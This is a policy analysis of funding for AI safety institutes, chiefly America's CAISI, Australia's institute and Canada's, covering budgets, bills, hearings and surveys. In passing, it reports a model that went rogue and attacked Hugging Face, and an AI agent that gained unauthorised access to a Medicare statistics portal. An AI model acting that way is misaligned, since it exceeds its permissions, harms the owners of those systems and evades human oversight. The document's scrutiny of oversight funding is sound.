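About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of leading models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". That aim has little to do with the safety testing that other countries' institutes do.

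The request includes 34 new posts, among them five evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. The increase comes to about $472,000 per post, close to the $454,000 implied by the think tank IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI. But NIST assumes lower salaries than IFP and budgets more for contracts and equipment. Pay and benefits account for only about a third of the increase.

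NIST also estimated that the increase would let CAISI publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. Dividing the increase by the number of extra reports gives about $4 million each in the first year and $2.3 million from 2029, although the same staff would also do research and unpublished tests. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which made published reports an awkward measure of its work.

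### The House, the Senate and the stopgap

In its report on the 2027 spending bill, H.R. 8845, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI, roughly half of what the administration had requested. This sum also has to cover grants for research on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee did not say how large the grants should be, but if they totaled $5 million, CAISI would have no more for testing than in 2026.

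The committee gave NIST other AI tasks without specifying separate sums for them. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, NIST would have to create a voluntary security framework for AI systems and publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. CAISI would probably do some of this work, since the committee names it as the channel for NIST's work on AI testing and standards.

The $15 million appears only in the committee's report. The bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives NIST's research account $1 billion, and its NIST paragraphs do not mention CAISI.

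The Senate Appropriations Committee published its version on 12 November. A summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists a total of $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions artificial intelligence among the fields it supports, but does not state CAISI's share.

Neither version is law. A stopgap signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. If NIST keeps CAISI at its 2026 rate, the centre has about $2 million for the ten weeks to 11 December. Until Congress passes a larger budget, NIST would have to find the money for the 34 new posts elsewhere.

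Congress was not close to a full agreement on spending in late November. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Patty Murray, who is expected to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted another stopgap until they take over in January. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over defence and war spending, among other issues. Jared Bass, who leads a coalition for education funding, was more hopeful in Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026), taking the Senate's recent run of bills as a sign that lawmakers wanted to finish soon.

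These disputes could keep CAISI's budget at $10 million well into 2027, even though none of them is about CAISI and both the administration and the House committee proposed an increase. A shutdown would be worse, since the one in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, a long interruption for an institute whose subject changes every few months.

### Bills for $20 million and $100 million

The largest American figures come from bills that would authorise spending but not provide the money. H.R. 9363, sponsored by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $15 million in the House committee's report is less than the bill would authorise for a year.

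Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for all the duties it assigns to CAISI and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that he expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the full House. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million.

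A House rule reported by Transformer better explains why the bill has a figure that its sponsor considers too low than uncertainty about the right amount does. According to Transformer's two sources, the rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Transformer reported that the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call and FedScoop both say Obernolte offered one and withdrew it. Babin's warning against authorising CAISI in a way that might "undermine future progress on the bill" still suggests that a larger sum would have caused trouble later.

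If so, the $20 million reflects a limit on spending rather than an estimate of CAISI's needs. It is less than the $26 million that IFP calculated for a limited version of CAISI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte had already proposed authorising $100 million for CAISI in the Great American AI Act, a draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent auditors of AI companies. It would override many state AI laws too. Transformer judged that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, since most Democrats found the override too broad. The two sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft as separate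 bills.

| Proposal | Amount | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's 2027 budget | $27m for one year | budget request | Congress has not passed a 2027 budget |
| House committee's report on H.R. 8845 | up to $15m for one year | proposed allocation | same |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | authorisation | approved by the House Science Committee |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | authorisation | withdrawn |
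| Great American AI Act | $100m | authorisation | draft; sponsors pursued separate bills |

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The partnership behind the $100 million proposal may not last that long. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, in November and might proceed without him. The roundup also reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills, so CAISI's supporters could look there for help with a new bill.

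### Requests from outside Congress

Advocacy groups have mostly asked for more money without naming an amount. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level (ARI 2026). The signatories included universities, technology companies and AI safety groups. IFP was one of them, but the letter does not use IFP's costed budgets for CAISI.

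Because the letter named no figure, it was easier for 26 organisations to sign and for Congress to satisfy with little money. A few weeks later, the House committee recommended $15 million for CAISI, which was an increase but less than a fifth of IFP's $84 million for a fully equipped version. The committee's plan would also cut NIST's total funding by $547 million, although the letter had asked for an increase. Like the British Treasury, the signatories argued mainly on the grounds of national innovation and competitiveness.

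OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. An AI company's endorsement is useful evidence that CAISI's tests have technical value, but the company has its own interest in the outcome, because CAISI is a civilian body whose tests are voluntary and the likely alternative in 2026 was a larger role for security officials. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought companies might change their release plans if they feared security officials would slow them down.

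### The July 2026 hearing

The House Science Committee returned to CAISI's budget in July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, whether CAISI had enough resources.

Kratsios replied that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", citing the difficulty of recruiting testers on government pay. FedScoop's account of the hearing gives no figure from him. His answer went no further than the administration's existing request, but it put a senior White House official on record in favour of a larger CAISI only weeks after other officials had stopped its publications.

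Obernolte said that CAISI's work matters more as models improve, and that the attack on Hugging Face underscored this. He again said CAISI needs close to $100 million a year.

The attack shows that a leading company can lose control of a model, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to test for that risk. It is weaker evidence for a particular budget, because no amount of funding would have required OpenAI to show CAISI the model or act on the test results.

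### Did CAISI's tests affect decisions?

Two disputes over new models in 2026 suggest that even when CAISI had findings, they had little influence. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that in June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests only days before access ended.

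According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the outcome. The officials and advisers who shaped it included the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the investor David Sacks. Transformer reproduces Politico's list of officials in the early discussions of Mythos, which includes nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration afterwards, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

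These episodes suggest that money was not CAISI's main problem, because it apparently tested the Anthropic technology on its existing budget. With more money, it might have tested more thoroughly, but officials would still not have had to take the results into account.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports while they implemented an executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times. This instruction was also unrelated to funding. Some of Cairncross's colleagues were annoyed with him because they believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House memo on national security also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

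There is a reasonable case for withholding details that could help criminals, such as how a model breaks into networks, but CAISI could still publish how capable a model is, as the British institute does. A complete halt to publication also makes it harder for Congress to judge whether a larger budget would be well spent. The White House also did not release the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

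CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and a department official told reporters that his appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent director in November. A bigger budget would make the job more attractive but would not protect a new director from early dismissal.

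In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The following month, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

People close to the subject disagree about whether this helps. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being nearer the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. With $100 million and direct access to the White House, CAISI would influence more decisions than it does today, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its results.

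### What money could do without new powers

The British institute is the best evidence that CAISI could probably find more vulnerabilities with a larger staff, even without new powers from Congress. The British institute has no legal power over companies either, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none from CAISI.

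Funding may not explain the whole difference, though. The British institute also has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI may also have found faults that it could not disclose. Still, political standing alone does not easily explain the difference, because finding a weakness in a model takes testers and time.

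NIST's accounts also suggest that CAISI might not be able to spend a large increase quickly. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it, and its 81 AI posts produced 67 full years of work. These figures cover all of NIST's AI programme, so they do not prove that CAISI itself underspent. NIST kept the leftover money and planned to commit $70 million in 2026, well above that year's funding of $56 million. But NIST would struggle to absorb another $90 million at once, given that it needs an extra year to spend $13 million.

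H.R. 9363 would also limit CAISI's growth by capping the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap because he did not yet know the right number. If the cap were tight, extra money would go to contractors, computing or grants.

Money and authority therefore solve different problems. On $10 million a year, CAISI cannot cover every important kind of risk, and the $27 million the administration requested would let it test more models in more ways. As in Britain, extra tests would help most when the company wants to know about its model's faults, but they would achieve little when an official would rather not hear the result.

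Congress can protect CAISI's budget more easily than its independence. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 spending deal barred agencies from shifting funds without congressional approval to relocate staff or to cut a programme's employees or money by more than 5%. An informal request that officials report to the White House may not involve shifting funds, in which case this restriction would not apply.

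H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not oblige companies to accept its findings. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and should move elsewhere in government. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The draft Great American AI Act would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

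Some useful powers would cost almost nothing. Congress could require the Commerce Department to obtain a CAISI assessment before it restricts a model, and to publish a version without the dangerous details. Had this been law in June, CAISI's tests would have been part of the decision on Anthropic's models, at no more than the cost of writing them up. But the bill would need either the signature of a president whose officials had just told CAISI to stop publishing or enough votes to override his veto. A larger budget may be easier to get.

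## Australia: A$29.8 million over four years against calls for up to A$100 million a year

Australia's AI Safety Institute has something that CAISI's supporters still want from Congress: funding that continues each year without a new decision. There isn't much of it, though. Over its first four years the institute gets an average of A$7.5 million a year, about half of CAISI's $10 million after conversion. Australians who have named a figure recommend between A$8 million and A$100 million a year. (An Australian dollar was worth roughly 70 US cents in the second half of 2026.)

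### The allocation, year by year

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, announced the institute on 25 November 2025 without saying how much funding it would receive. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), he promised reporters that it would be "funded to do its job properly" and left the amount to the mid-year budget update. The government published the update on 17 December, according to Hawker Britton's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (2025-26)* (2025).

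The Australian Government's *Appendix A* of the update gives A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that, with no end date. *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared for senators, repeats both figures. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) also published the yearly amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

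| Financial year (from 1 July) | Allocation |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3,587,000 |
| 2026–27 | A$10,526,000 |
| 2027–28 | A$7,754,000 |
| 2028–29 | A$7,981,000 |
| Four-year total | A$29,848,000 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | about A$7.9 million |

The correct total is therefore A$29.8 million. The A$29.9 million in most press reports probably comes from adding rounded yearly amounts. The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall gives A$29.4 million in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), which matches no figure in the budget papers and is probably a mistake. Some reports give A$3.5 million for the first year, which is A$3.587 million truncated rather than rounded.

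These discrepancies are trivial compared with a request for A$100 million a year, but how the funding changes from year to year matters more. It peaks in 2026–27 and then drops by 26%. Set-up costs could explain the peak, but the drop means that the permanent institute will be smaller than the one Australia is now building. Funding for the later years is only planned, and any future budget can raise or cut it.

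All the money is "departmental", the budget category for a department's own running costs. The category that usually covers grants is zero in every year. The institute already works with outside researchers, but it has no separate fund for them like the British institute's Alignment Project.

At the American rates in IFP's costings for CAISI, A$10.5 million would support roughly 16 employees and A$7.9 million roughly 12. Australian salaries may be lower, which would let the institute hire a few more.

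The institute's duties would suit a larger body. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, called it "a national testing capability", Weatherall reports. He tasked it with testing new models, helping regulators and agencies respond to AI, and shaping AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. It is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks of interacting AI agents, and with CSIRO on alignment. Job advertisements quoted by the blog hey.paris also list weapons misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence on public information and wider systemic risks. If 12 people split those five subjects, each would get two or three people, with nobody left to manage the institute or advise regulators.

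The same mid-year update provided A$225 million over four years for AI systems and training in the public service, according to *Funding Boost in MYEFO for Federal Government's AI Systems* (Athwal, 2025). That is about seven and a half times the institute's allocation.

### Who asked for how much

In January 2025, ten months before the government announced the institute, the policy and research charity Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for A$8–50 million a year in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). The charity argued that the government needs its own technical experts to oversee AI, and that Australia had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to an institute. The royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, had also called for technical expertise in overseeing automated systems.

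Most of the submission, however, is about economics. It puts the value of AI to Australia at A$45–600 billion a year by 2030 and describes the cost of an institute as 0.001–0.1% of the benefits of faster adoption. Getting that range requires dividing the smallest budget (A$8 million) by the largest benefit and the largest budget (A$50 million) by the smallest benefit. The calculation also counts everything AI might add to the economy, but an institute should get credit only for the part that would not have happened without it. Neither budget can be derived from such a percentage, and the charity's summary of its case doesn't list the staff or tests that either would pay for.

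The highest figure comes from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. Chaney (2026) proposed "no more than $100 million a year" in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published on the website Pearls and Irritations in April. She bases her proposal on the British institute, which she says gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's and "as a result" sees new models early, including Anthropic's Mythos, an opportunity Australia did not have. She expects a larger institute to attract leading researchers, deal directly with AI developers and influence global standards while other countries are still writing them.

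CAISI has agreements to test unreleased models from several companies on about a ninth of the British institute's budget, which counts against the claim that money buys access. Developers probably give the American government access because of its power over them, and the British government access partly because its testers are good. More money could help Australia gain access through the quality of its testing, but only after its institute has hired good testers and they have found something.

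Chaney does not provide a costed list of tasks either. But A$100 million is about US$70 million, which is between the American budgets of US$59.2 million and US$84 million that the Center for a New American Security and IFP calculated from staff numbers. IFP's limited version of CAISI, which would run only basic tests, would cost about A$37 million. These are reasonable benchmarks for an institute that builds its own tests, since building a test costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. An institute that mostly borrows tests from Britain could spend less.

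| Recommendation | Amount a year | Multiple of the four-year average (A$7.5m) | Multiple of the peak year (A$10.5m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors, low end | A$8m | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Good Ancestors, high end | A$50m | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Chaney | up to A$100m | 13.4 | 9.5 |

The headline total of A$29.8 million makes the gap to Chaney's figure look like about three to one, because it covers four years.

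The government allocated almost exactly the low end of Good Ancestors' range, so a minister could fairly answer the group's campaign by saying that the government had followed its advice. The top of the range is six times the bottom, which gives a finance department little reason to pay more than the bottom.

Other supporters have not specified an amount. ATSE, the academy of technological sciences and engineering, had recommended an institute shortly before the announcement, which it welcomed in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025). The Actuaries Institute, the actuaries' professional body, listed the AI safety institute among its budget priorities in *Climate adaptation, AI safety and health reform critical for Budget* (2026). Participants at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026 strongly supported proposals for a significantly higher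 budget, according to Weatherall, whose account includes no figure.

### What surveys have asked

Campaigners often cite surveys to show that Australians want more done about AI. The reported results of the three main surveys don't include how much people want the government to spend.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Closest question to funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | 139 professionals | late 2025 | what would stop you from joining the institute |
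| Safe AI Campaign | 2,010 adults | 20–28 January 2026 | whether the institute will be effective |
| University of Queensland | 933 Australians | 2025 | whether government should put managing risk ahead of innovation |

Only the Good Ancestors poll included a funding figure. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), the charity polled people with expertise in AI safety and policy about what would attract them to the institute and what would put them off. More than half said that funding of less than A$10 million a year would be a deal breaker, and 90% said the same of an overly bureaucratic culture. The most popular attraction was the chance to make international connections, which 67.9% chose.

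A$10 million is therefore the budget below which many specialists say they would not take a job at the institute, not the budget they recommend. The institute's funding exceeds that level in only one of its first four years. If the answers are sincere, the fall to A$7.8 million in 2027–28 could make it harder to recruit just as the first employees start to leave. But refusing a hypothetical job is easy, and someone offered a real one might care more about the work than the budget.

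The poll also covered what the institute should work on. Most respondents (58.2%) chose the more expensive option, an institute that works on both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Another 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11.2% on broader harms.

The second survey, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), covers the general public. Talbot Mills Research ran it online with quotas for age, gender and region, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, hosts the results. Only 9% of respondents had heard of either the institute or the National AI Plan, the government strategy it belongs to. Respondents then read that the institute was intended to "strengthen Australia's ability to keep people safe from AI" by sharing expertise, coordinating the government's response and supporting regulators.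 Afterwards, 57% expected the approach to be effective, but only 12% chose "very effective". Another 24% expected it to be ineffective, and 18% were unsure.

Hardly any respondents knew of the institute beforehand, so the 57% mostly reflects their reaction to that description, which gives the institute's good intentions but not its size or its lack of power over companies. A description that included "about a dozen staff" might have produced a different number.

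The technical report on the University of Queensland's AI risk survey is dated 26 November 2025, according to *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026). In psychologist Michael Noetel's summary of the main results, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 23% trusted technology companies to ensure its safety. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Asked which worried them more, 74% said the government would regulate AI too little and 26% said too much. An earlier round, covered in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, found that about eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

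These large majorities support having a safety institute, but their support doesn't show whether its budget should be A$8 million or A$800 million.

### Why a survey would struggle to set the budget

If a poll asked Australians how much to spend, the answer would depend heavily on who was asked. Good Ancestors had campaigned for an institute, and people who follow its work or belong to the same professional circles are more likely to answer its polls than people who think AI risk is overblown. Many of the 139 respondents could also expect to benefit from a bigger institute, as employees or research partners. This matters little for a question about recruitment, because the people who might apply are the ones to ask, but a sample of expert opinion on public spending drawn from the same group would lean towards a high figure.

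The numbers in the question also influence the answer. Few people have any idea what an AI safety institute should cost, so they take a figure in the question as a clue. A respondent who reads "less than A$10 million a year" may conclude that A$10 million is the minimum for a serious institute. If the poll had used A$3 million or A$30 million, many might have accepted that as the minimum instead. The unit also influences the answer. Chaney calls A$100 million a rounding error against a federal budget of A$735 billion, and it is about 0.014% of that budget. It is also about A$3.60 for every Australian, compared with 27 cents at present, or more than 13 times the existing budget. These descriptions are all accurate, but they would probably get different levels of support.

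People are also poor at adjusting their survey answers to the amounts involved. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may agree to A$20 million in one survey and just as readily to A$200 million in another, because both answers express the same concern. The Queensland results contain a possible example. When asked about delaying advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% of respondents would accept a delay of ten years, and a majority still supported a delay of 50 years, which many of them would not outlive. Perhaps they place little value on having advanced AI sooner. But if people treat 10 and 50 years alike, they are unlikely to distinguish carefully between A$50 million and A$100 million.

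A better survey could test for these problems by dividing respondents at random into three groups and asking each about a different amount, A$8 million, A$50 million or A$100 million a year, with the same list of what the money would buy. If about the same share of every group called its amount "about right", the amounts would mean nothing to them. The survey could also require respondents to take the money from another programme. Even then, it would measure what voters are willing to pay, and officials would still need a costed list of tasks to know how much money the institute needs.

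### The argument that safety pays for itself

Both Good Ancestors and Chaney present the institute mainly as an investment. They argue that safer AI will earn the public's trust, that people who trust AI will adopt it sooner, and that faster adoption will make the country richer. Australia could also sell its testing expertise abroad. The British Treasury makes a similar argument about security and growth, but Australian surveys make it possible to examine each step of the argument more closely.

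The institute itself is unlikely to raise trust in AI. Nine in ten respondents told the Queensland researchers that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust, but the institute cannot require any of these. Almost no one had heard of the institute in January 2026, so it could not have reassured many people. The share who thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits was 46% in the Safe AI Campaign's surveys in both August 2025, before the institute was announced, and January 2026. There is no sign yet of an effect, though this is a weak test because the institute had barely begun work.

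The link between trust and adoption has the most evidence, though that evidence is mixed. In the January survey, 34% of people who used AI thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 46% of all adults. Among non-users, 80% thought AI was arriving too fast, compared with 52% of users. Mistrust may keep people from using AI, but using it may also make people like it more. Age makes the link harder to interpret, since people over 60 are both the most worried and the least likely to use AI, and retired people have fewer work tasks to hand over to it.

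Despite public mistrust of AI, 58% of Australians in the same survey used it for work or personal purposes. The public as a whole was more worried than hopeful about it. Ayres noted this contradiction when he announced the institute, calling Australians "big adopters" of a technology that many of them are apprehensive about.

57% of the Queensland respondents named privacy when asked what stops people from using AI, and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. An institute that checks whether a model can help build a weapon does nothing about privacy, but it might reduce distrust of the companies if it published its reports and the companies visibly acted on them.

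The growth figures come from forecasts of adoption. Good Ancestors cites a forecast by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, that fast adoption would produce 156% more economic value a year by 2030 than slow adoption, or 2.56 times as much. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* presents this as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". That wording implies that trust accounts for the whole difference, but adoption also depends on price, skills, software quality and how easily a business can reorganise its work. Chaney's figure of A$115 billion a year appears to come from the same forecast, because it is 2.56 times the A$45 billion at the bottom of Good Ancestors' range.

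If slow adoption is worth A$45 billion a year and fast adoption A$115 billion, the difference is A$70 billion a year. An institute that cost A$100 million a year would pay for itself if it secured one seven-hundredth of that difference. This threshold is low, like the British Treasury's, but it doesn't show that the institute would contribute anything.

The claim about exports has the least support. Good Ancestors expects the world market for AI assurance (tools and services that check whether AI is safe and reliable) to reach $276 billion by 2030, and believes Australia's record in mining safety, aviation and food biosecurity will help it win a share. Chaney argues that testing businesses gather where oversight is strong and credible. Neither gives an example of a government AI institute that has created such an industry. The British institute, the obvious candidate, gives its testing software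 away, which helps private testers everywhere, including Britain's competitors.

Australia also starts from a weak position because it imports its most advanced AI. As hey.paris points out, testing a model that is already on sale around the world does more to document a danger than to prevent it. The blog suggests that Australia specialise, for example in testing how well AI used in government services handles Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. This work is so specific to Australia that nobody else is likely to do it, which is a good reason for Australia to fund it but also means that few foreign customers would buy it.

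The argument from avoided harm has fewer steps because it does not depend on how Australians feel about chatbots. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, a press release on a 2025 expert survey, reports that experts rated the consequences of criminals gaining dangerous capabilities from AI as "severe", defined as 200–1,000 Australian deaths or A$2–20 billion in economic harm a year. If the harm were A$2 billion a year, the present institute would cover its cost by preventing 0.4% of it, while Chaney's would have to prevent 5%. Whether a testing body in Canberra can prevent that much through its testing is an open question.

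### Pocock's questions and Ayres's answers

David Pocock, an independent senator, was pressing for an institute before Australia had one. In August 2024, after a hearing on what Britain and Canada spent, he said a similar commitment "seems very doable to me", according to a press release on Medianet (2024). Ed Husic, the industry minister at the time, had set up temporary expert groups instead.

Pocock returned to the subject on 2 June (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026) at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question ministers and officials about spending. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP, says he asked why the institute had so little money compared with its British and Canadian counterparts, and why the government had not publicly announced the appointment of Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, as its head.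 He called the government "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

The comparison with Britain is much stronger than the one with Canada, because Britain's planned budget was about 15 times Australia's yearly average and Canada's was only about a third larger.

Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was one element of a three-part national plan. The plan's other two aims, capturing AI's economic opportunities and spreading the benefits, do not fund model testing. He also said that the government had deliberately set the institute up inside a department, as Britain and Canada had done. This is a fair defence of the institute's place within government, but Pocock had asked about its funding.

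Ayres also said the institute would get "stronger and better over time". Staff do improve with experience, and the institute was recruiting more of them. But the government's own figures show the budget falling by more than a quarter two financial years after the hearing's, so a larger institute would need a new decision. Ayres did not give a costed list of tasks to show that A$29.8 million was enough, and Pocock's comparison with other countries did not establish how much the institute would need.

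### The Medicare breach and the proposed regulator

The argument changed in the second half of 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, OpenAI learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government disclosed it in September and ordered an urgent investigation. The company said the access was unintentional and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

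On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the investigation's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026; iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Companies will have to report cyber incidents and cases where their AI does not behave as intended. The regulator will check safety measures during the development and use of AI, assess serious risks, independently evaluate models and impose heavy fines. The government plans to put the mandatory safety measures in an AI bill in 2027 and will consider changing criminal law.

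The breach is better evidence for the reporting duty than for a larger testing budget. OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done, and nothing then obliged it to tell anyone. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in the Australian parliament that disclosure was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a duty to report. Such a duty costs the government little, and hiring more testers in Canberra could not replace it.

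Independent evaluations require the same scarce specialists that the institute is trying to hire. If the institute does this work for the regulator, a dozen or so people will have to produce results that hold up when a company contests a large fine. If the regulator hires its own testers, two small public bodies will compete for the same candidates.

The government does not appear to have allocated any money to the regulator so far, or to have increased the institute's funding. *Federal Budget Backs AI With $70 Million Accelerator and Major Agency Trials* (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026) reported that the May 2026 budget put A$70 million into a programme called the AI Accelerator. The budget also supported the institute, but it seems to have confirmed the existing sum, since accounts from June and July still gave the institute's total as between A$29 million and A$30 million. New money would usually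 appear in the next mid-year update. Only part of any funding for the regulator would be comparable with the calls for A$50 million or A$100 million, because those were for testing and advice, and part of a regulator's budget goes to inspectors and lawyers.

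## Canada, Singapore, the European Union and others, compared on one measure

Initial funding for Canada's institute, which Senator Pocock described as better funded than Australia's, averaged C$10 million a year. Several other institutes get similar sums, but their work differs so much that the totals are a poor guide to how much testing each government pays for.

### Canada

The Canadian government promised the money in its April 2024 budget, C$50 million over five years from 2024–25, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) repeated the sum that November and called it an initial budget. (The Canadian institute also shortens its name to CAISI. Here CAISI always means the American centre.)

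More than half of the C$50 million goes to outside researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, receives C$27 million to run the part of the programme in which scientists propose their own projects. If that grant covers the same five years, C$4.6 million a year remains for a policy office in the industry department, international work and projects at the National Research Council. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) counts 13 of these projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and autonomous agents. Australia's institute has no grants budget, so its A$7.5 million a year probably buys more in-house work than Canada's C$10 million, which weakens Pocock's comparison.

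In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The government set no period for spending it, but the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) presented the strategy as a five-year plan. If the money is spread over five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while both the new money and its earlier funding last. The new C$50 million is less than 2% of the C$2.7 billion the government committed when it launched the strategy.

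BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists several AI measures in the November budget, none of them for the institute. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the institute to study cyber defence, days after an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) does not make clear whether the C$2 million is part of June's C$50 million.

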